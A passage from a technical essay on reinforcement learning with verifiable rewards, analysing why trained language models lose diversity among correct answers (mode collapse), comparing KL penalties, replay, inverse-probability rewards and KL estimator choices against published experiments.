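This has no linear term. The problem is hard to see in the printed expansion because it has log R* and log(1 − R*) where it should have R* and 1 − R*. Correcting this makes the coefficient of (R* − R) equal to (R* − R)/(R(1 − R)), which is also zero at the target.

The entropy step has a different flaw. Tan and Hong show that the cross-entropy from π* to π_λ, minus the entropy of π_λ, is approximately −(1/β − λ)·Cov(log π_λ, r). Cui and colleagues' theorem has the same form, with the learning rate η in place of 1/β − λ, so Tan and Hong choose η to make the two equal. On the path, 1/β − λ(n) is e^(−βn)/β, which gives the condition η = e^(−βn)/β.

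A natural gradient step of size η on the reward multiplies each probability by exp(η·r) and rescales, so it adds η to λ. With this learning rate, one step adds all the remaining tilt, so π_{n+1} is the target itself. The entropy on the right-hand side of the supposed law is then H(π*) for every n, so it can't track an accuracy that rises during training. At β = 0.1, the step is 10.5 times as large as the continuous flow's progress in one unit of time.

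The two steps also need opposite conditions. When the target accuracy is close to 1, the straight line holds only while the model's error rate is many times the target's, so a lot of tilt must remain. The entropy step assumes that very little remains. If the target is right 99.99 per cent of the time and the model 90 per cent, the remaining tilt is 7.0, and the entropy step replaces e⁷, about 1,100, with 1 + 7, or 8. Once the remaining tilt is small enough for that replacement to be accurate, the divergence is quadratic rather than linear.

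Even a sound derivation would have been about different quantities from the ones in the experiments:

- Cui and colleagues measured entropy per token, and the theory uses the entropy of whole responses. If a response has 1,000 tokens and entropy per token falls from 0.5 to 0.4 nats, exp(H) falls by about 10 per cent when H is the entropy per token, and by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ when H is the entropy of the response. Under the second version, accuracy would reach its ceiling almost as soon as entropy began to fall.
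- In the experiments, entropy comes from training prompts and accuracy from validation problems. The formula covers only the first.
- The theory averages the exponential of the divergence over prompts, while the stated result takes the exponential of the average entropy. These can be far apart when prompts differ in difficulty.
- The experiments had no KL penalty, so there was no target with a finite β.

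If a prompt's wrong responses are much more varied than its correct ones, the tilted path predicts that entropy falls almost linearly as accuracy rises. When H is small, exp(H) is close to 1 + H, so measurements over a narrow range of entropy per token might not distinguish this line from Cui and colleagues' curve. The formula may therefore explain the downward trend, but it doesn't specifically predict an exponential.

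The two accounts differ more clearly about the end of training. Cui and colleagues place the ceiling at zero entropy, where a model gives a single response to each prompt, whereas the tilted path ends with the reference model's full spread of correct responses.

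## 2025–2026: why trained models miss the target distribution

Much of the RLVR training described so far, including DAPO, used no KL penalty. At β = 0, every split between A and B in the four-response example is equally good, so the training algorithm determines which split a run approaches.

### How the ordinary gradient separates equal answers

Give each response its own adjustable score z, and let the model be the softmax of these scores, so that π(y) is proportional to exp(z_y). Ordinary gradient ascent on the average reward then changes each score at the rate

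dz_i/dt = π_i·(r_i − E_π[r])

With a 0-or-1 reward, E_π[r] is the accuracy a, and every correct response beats the average by 1 − a. The log-ratio of two probabilities is the difference between their scores, so for two correct responses

d log(π_A/π_B)/dt = (π_A − π_B)·(1 − a)

At the start of the example this is (0.30 − 0.03)·0.67, or about 0.18. The gap between A and B grows even though both earn the same reward, because each score changes in proportion to how often the model already gives that answer. Natural gradient flow lacks the factor π_i, so it keeps the ratio of A to B at 10 to 1.

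It's possible to work out how far apart they get. Dividing A's equation by B's gives dz_A/dz_B = exp(z_A − z_B), which means that exp(−z_B) − exp(−z_A) stays constant throughout training. The same holds for C and D, and the four scores always add up to the same total. Together these facts determine the whole path:

| Accuracy | A to B, ordinary gradient | A to B, natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
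| 80% | 31 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 90% | 51 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 99% | 234 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

B's share of the correct answers has dropped from 9 per cent to 0.4 per cent by the time accuracy reaches 99 per cent. The ratio has no upper limit, but it grows ever more slowly because the factor 1 − a shrinks as wrong answers disappear. A language model shares its weights across all responses and usually trains with a more elaborate optimiser, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect in a real run.

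### Dividing the reward by the probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) gives the general form of this equation. For any two outcomes, the log-ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate π_i·A_i − π_j·A_j, where A is the advantage (the reward minus the current average). An outcome here is the end result, such as a particular graph or molecule, rather than the exact text. The paper concludes that collapse follows inevitably from the expected-reward objective itself, whatever the exploration strategy, entropy bonus or optimiser.

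The equation is right, but that conclusion goes too far, because natural gradient flow maximises the same expected reward without separating equally rewarded outcomes, and a KL penalty gives the objective a different optimum. (The abstract states that the log-ratio changes linearly with the difference in reward, which is the rule for the natural gradient.)

The paper also describes a point of no return, after which the leading outcome must come to dominate. This claim fails when rewards differ. Suppose the leading outcome has a reward of 0.9 and a rare outcome has a reward of 1. As the leading outcome's probability grows, the average reward approaches 0.9 and the leading outcome's advantage disappears, while the rare outcome still has an advantage of about 0.1. With exact gradients, the rare outcome eventually dominates, but in a real run the model may never sample it.

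The proposed correction divides each reward by the current probability of its outcome and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. The scores then follow

dz_i/dt = r_i − π_i·Σ r

where the sum runs over all outcomes. They stop moving when each probability is proportional to its reward, and the paper proves that the model converges to this point. In the four-response example the log-ratio of A to B now starts out falling at a rate of 0.54, and the two end up with one half each.

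So the method doesn't recover π*. Like MARA, it replaces the reference model's proportions with an even split. It also makes probability proportional to the reward rather than to its exponential, which is a problem if wrong answers receive any reward. If one correct answer receives a reward of 1 and each of a thousand wrong answers receives 0.01, the wrong answers together get 91 per cent of the probability.

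The outcome probabilities are unknown in practice, so the GRPO version counts outcomes within each group of sampled responses. If one answer appears twelve times in a group of 16 and another appears once, the rarer answer receives twelve times as much reward per appearance, with a cap to prevent extreme values. The program therefore needs a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome.

The main test used Gemma-3 4B, a small open model from Google, on puzzles with a known, finite list of valid answers. The scores are the percentage of all valid answers that the trained model found:

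| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| 3D block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The low scores occurred even though all three methods included a KL penalty towards the pretrained model and FlowRL targets a full distribution. The paper gives no score for the model before training, so some of the missing answers may have been rare from the start. The results also varied erratically with group size. On causal graphs, with the same limit on the correction, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9, 25.6 and 42.2 per cent.

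A small grid experiment shows the feedback loop more directly. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 routes led to one and only 7 to the other. If all 42 routes were equally likely, the first end point would get five-sixths of the visits. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both end points early on but later sent nearly all visits to the first. The correction counts only end points, so it kept the two about equally common, but the model still settled on a few routes to each.

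For drug-like molecules, adding the correction to REINVENT raised the number of unique molecules above a quality threshold from 5,695 to 7,371 on one task and from 1 to 1,478 on a harder one. The baseline found only one good molecule on the harder task, so it had no varied set of solutions to lose. That result is therefore better evidence about search than about collapse.

### Sampling noise that lowers entropy

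The softmax equation uses exact averages. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, point to a second cause, one that remains even when the average update is zero. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the chi-squared penalty.)

They describe reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward as imitation of a moving target: the current model, conditioned on success. Call it π⁺. It gives each correct response the probability π(y)/a and each wrong one zero, so in the example it is always a mixture of A and B. The forward KL from this target to the model is

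KL(π⁺‖π) = −log a

Minimising this divergence therefore means maximising the log of the accuracy a, which is the objective of a recent method, MaxRL. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the accuracy itself. On any one prompt the two gradients point in the same direction, but MaxRL multiplies the gradient by 1/a, which gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves.

Huang and colleagues prove that an ideal update, one that raises reward while staying close to the current model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the target π⁺ does not change. But actual updates are computed from a limited number of samples, so noise affects them.

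To isolate it, they consider a model that trains on its own samples with a reward of 1 for every response. The average update is exactly zero, but expected entropy can still fall. If the model gives two answers with equal probability, a random update in either direction makes the probabilities less equal. Opposite updates to the answers' scores cancel on average, but both reduce entropy.

The theorem requires entropy to be a concave function of the weights along every possible update. With two answers and softmax scores, this holds only until the more likely answer reaches a probability of about 82 per cent. Beyond that, small random steps with zero mean raise expected entropy. The theorem can therefore explain how noise makes a balanced model favour one answer, but not why the model would end up giving only that answer.

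In one experiment, every response received a reward of −1. The theorem still predicts that entropy will fall in expectation, because the average change in each response's score is zero. The usual explanation for falling entropy is that likely responses are sampled more often and so reinforced more. By that reasoning, entropy should rise here, because likely responses are punished more. Suppose the model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent. In four samples out of five, the common answer is punished and its score falls by 0.2 units, which raises entropy slightly. In the fifth, the rare answer is punished and the common answer's score rises by 0.8, which lowers entropy by a larger amount. The score changes average zero, but the few large drops in entropy outweigh the many small rises.

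Huang and colleagues report this pattern when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school mathematics, so frequent reinforcement of common answers can't fully explain falling entropy. But they used one random seed, and a claim about an average over runs needs many.

It's harder to say how much noise contributes in normal training. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, so a group whose responses all earn the same reward produces no reward gradient and no noise. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, subtracting a baseline consistently slowed the loss of entropy while the final training reward stayed similar, so noise is a plausible contributor. Varying the step size and group size could separate its effect from the softmax effect. According to the theory, the entropy lost to noise in one step is proportional to the square of the step size and inversely proportional to the number of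 samples. Smaller steps and larger groups should therefore reduce that loss even if training covers the same distance, but would not change the path in the table above.

### Penalising only changes among correct answers

The ordinary KL penalty protects diversity inefficiently. In the four-response example, a model that always answers A has a KL of 1.204 nats from the reference model. Raising the accuracy from 33 to 100 per cent, which is the purpose of the training, accounts for 1.109 nats, and losing B accounts for only 0.095. A penalty strong enough to preserve B therefore mostly discourages the model from answering correctly.

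The conditional KL penalty that Huang and colleagues propose charges only for the second part:

KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺)

where π_ref⁺ is the reference model conditioned on success. A model can reach perfect accuracy at no cost, as long as its correct answers keep their original proportions. For any positive weight, reward minus this penalty has its maximum at π_ref⁺ itself, with A at 0.909 and B at 0.091. This is the filter that Khalifa and colleagues used on GPT-2.

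To estimate the gradient, the method takes the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for each correct response in a group and subtracts the average over the correct responses. Correct responses with a log-ratio above the average lose some reward, and those below it receive a bonus. Wrong responses are unaffected. A group with fewer than two correct responses provides no signal. A correct answer missing from the group also gets no direct bonus, so the penalty has to act while the model still sometimes produces that answer.

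Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with GRPO. A conditional penalty of weight 1 preserved the distribution of correct responses about as well as an ordinary penalty of weight 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy over 20 passes through the data. The model trained with no penalty did better on problems similar to the training set but collapsed on Apex 2025, a much harder collection. The conditional penalty didn't preserve diversity perfectly, and Huang and colleagues attribute this to all responses sharing the model's parameters.

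They also measured the entropy of correct and wrong responses separately. Wrong responses had several times as much entropy as correct ones, which matches the assumption in the earlier explanation of why total entropy falls.

### Measuring the loss directly

To compare correct answers with one another, researchers need to know when two of them count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai et al., 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents. Its five types of task include colouring a graph, writing short Python functions, and choosing ingredients for a snack that meets nutritional limits.

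Their measure is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers to the same problem represent different solutions:

D = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is solution c's share of the correct answers. Unlike pass@k or a count of distinct answers, D doesn't rise just because the model is right more often. In the four-response example it is 0.165 for the reference model and for every π*, at any β. On the ordinary gradient's path it falls to 0.038 at 90 per cent accuracy and 0.008 at 99 per cent.

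For Qwen2.5-3B, D fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three training objectives, including MaxRL. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. The test problems were outside the training set, but the direction of the change matches the softmax equation.

Models in public use also concentrate their outputs on few answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but each set of eight contained an average of 1.16 different colourings. This result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning was the cause, because the model that GPT-5.6 Sol was tuned from wasn't available for comparison.

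The most useful test of the formula is a sweep of β. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B using Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty, at six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. On average over the three tasks where they could measure initial diversity, a larger β preserved more diversity and lowered accuracy. The formula predicts the change in accuracy but not the change in diversity. D is the same in every target distribution, so the runs with small β must have missed their targets.

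The softmax equation suggests why trained models miss the target. Suppose training at β = 0.1 has eliminated the wrong answers in the four-response example but pushed the ratio of A to B to 234 to 1. The penalty now pushes probability back towards B. It would shrink the log-ratio at a rate of 0.32 under the natural gradient, but only 0.003 under the ordinary gradient, because B's update still contains the factor π_B, which is tiny. The ratio grew about 70 times as fast at the start of training. Lowering β to 0.001 makes the pull another hundred times weaker. A training run of normal length would hardly move the model towards the target.

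The sweep came out very differently on two of the tasks at β = 0.3:

| Task | Method | Diversity (D) | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snack planning | KL penalty | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| Snack planning | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| Equation solving | KL penalty | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| Equation solving | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

(Replay is the paper's own method, described below.) In snack planning, the penalty kept both diversity and accuracy. The model started with a broad distribution worth keeping (D = 0.91), and its D after training was close to that, at 0.931. This is one of the few results in which a trained model's diversity matches the formula's prediction.

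In equation solving, where the model picks a sequence of algebraic operations from a menu, the penalty held accuracy down. The reference model's success rate probably explains the difference. At β = 0.3, the best possible model multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/0.3), or 28. That raises a 10 per cent chance of success to 76 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent chance to only about 3 per cent. The results for a larger model fit this account. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 per cent of the equation problems within eight attempts, compared with 88 per cent of the snack problems.

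### Replaying solutions the model has already found

In on-policy training, the model learns only from its latest samples. A rare solution seldom appears in them, and its expected update shrinks along with its probability. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid both difficulties by storing one correct example of each solution the model finds, up to 16 per problem. Each training step also raises the probability of the stored examples for one problem, weighting them equally.

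In the softmax model, replay raises a stored solution's score at a rate proportional to 1/k − π_b, where k is the number of stored solutions, so the push is strongest when the solution's probability is near zero. With exact averages and a fixed store, provably no stored solution's probability can approach zero. Replay can't help with solutions the model never found, and it moves the model towards an even split among the stored ones, which also differs from π*.

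One comparison, again with Qwen2.5-0.5B and averaged over the five tasks, separates the benefit of remembering from that of balancing:

| Training | Diversity (D) | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| With one stored solution per problem | 0.218 | 0.707 |
| With up to 16 stored solutions | 0.372 | 0.796 |

More than half of the gain in diversity came from rehearsing a single solution, which can't balance one solution against another. The gain probably arose because the model had often stopped learning under ordinary training. Dr. GRPO gets no signal from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong, and on the Python task only 1.5 per cent of groups contained both right and wrong answers. Increasing the group size from 16 to 24 responses, which should reduce sampling noise, raised average diversity only from 0.004 to 0.008. Noise therefore doesn't seem to be the main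 cause of low diversity in these runs, although the change in group size was modest.

A model trained without a penalty can also lose all its accuracy. In a single run on equation solving, Qwen2.5-7B trained with MaxRL reached a pass@8 of 0.365, then fell to zero and stayed there. With replay, it finished at 0.744. Exact gradient ascent on a softmax model's accuracy never lowers that accuracy, so neither the tilt nor the softmax equation explains this failure.

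On ordinary mathematics benchmarks, the checker checks only the final answer, so replay has only one solution per problem to store. Replay still helped on AMC23, a set of competition problems, where pass@32 was 0.875 before training, 0.767 after Dr. GRPO, and 0.850 with replay. MaxRL reached 0.850 without replay. MaxRL can't stop A from displacing B on a single prompt, because it follows the same path as ordinary training at a different speed. But it gives extra weight to rarely solved problems, which can still raise pass@k across a benchmark.

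### When the code penalises something else

Shah and colleagues showed that a run with a KL penalty doesn't always follow the gradient of J, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. A short calculation shows what different versions of the code optimise instead.

Let ρ = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for a sampled response. Three common estimators of the KL are

- k₁ = log ρ
- k₂ = (log ρ)²/2
- k₃ = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ

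Averaged over the model's responses, k₁ and k₃ both equal KL(π‖π_ref) exactly, and k₂ is an approximation. The gradient that training needs is the average of log ρ·∇log π. Code can subtract an estimate from the reward, where it acts as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. For whole responses sampled from the current model, this leads to:

| Estimator and place | Divergence whose gradient the code follows | Optimum |
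|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | π* |
| k₁ in the loss | none, the average gradient is zero | as if β were zero |
| k₂ in the loss | KL(π‖π_ref) | π* |
| k₃ in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π) | β·π_ref/(Λ − r) |
| k₃ in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | none |

Oddly, k₂ has the right gradient even though its value is wrong. GRPO commonly uses k₃ in the loss. The 1/ρ term in k₃ has gradient −(1/ρ)·∇log π, and averaging this over the model's responses is the same as averaging −∇log π over the reference model's responses. Training therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL, and its optimum is the forward-KL solution from the section on diversity, with Λ again slightly above the highest reward.

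The two optima can differ greatly. At β = 0.1, for the prompt that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, the forward-KL optimum is right 90 per cent of the time and π* about 2 per cent. Both optima keep the correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model, so this error can't by itself explain why B disappears.

In theory, k₃ in the loss should even protect B, because its average push on B doesn't vanish when B becomes rare. But the estimator acts on B only when the model samples it. If B has fallen from 3 per cent to one in 10,000, each sample of B has a weight of 300, and a run that never samples B gets no push. Replay provides a similar push on a schedule.

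Placing k₃ in the reward is worse because it makes rare responses rarer. The code subtracts 1/ρ from the reward, and 1/ρ is large for a response that has become rare. The corresponding objective rises without limit as the probability of any response that the reference model can produce approaches zero.

Most code also computes these estimates one token at a time. Each token's term in the loss then leaves out that token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. Even k₂ gives the exact gradient only if the code applies it to the whole response.

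### Which conditions hold in practice

Of the conditions for treating a tuned model as π*, a finite partition function is the easiest to meet. RLVR's 0-or-1 rewards guarantee it.

It is far less certain that β is positive. Many runs have no penalty, and stopping them early gives a tilted distribution only if training follows the natural gradient. A very small β formally satisfies the condition, but its pull on rare answers is too weak to matter in a run of normal length. A line or two of code determines whether the gradients are those of J, so the value of β in a paper isn't enough to identify the target. Two runs that both list β = 0.1 can have optima with very different accuracies.

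The experiments provide less evidence on whether a network can represent π*. Snack planning at β = 0.3 suggests that a small model can at least keep a broad set of solutions in roughly their original proportions while it trains. Of the experiments here, it is also the most favourable for describing a trained model by the formula, because the penalty is substantial and the reference model often succeeds and already gives varied answers. On hard problems trained with little or no penalty, where developers most want reinforcement learning to help, the final distribution depends on the optimiser, the sampling noise and which solutions the model found early.
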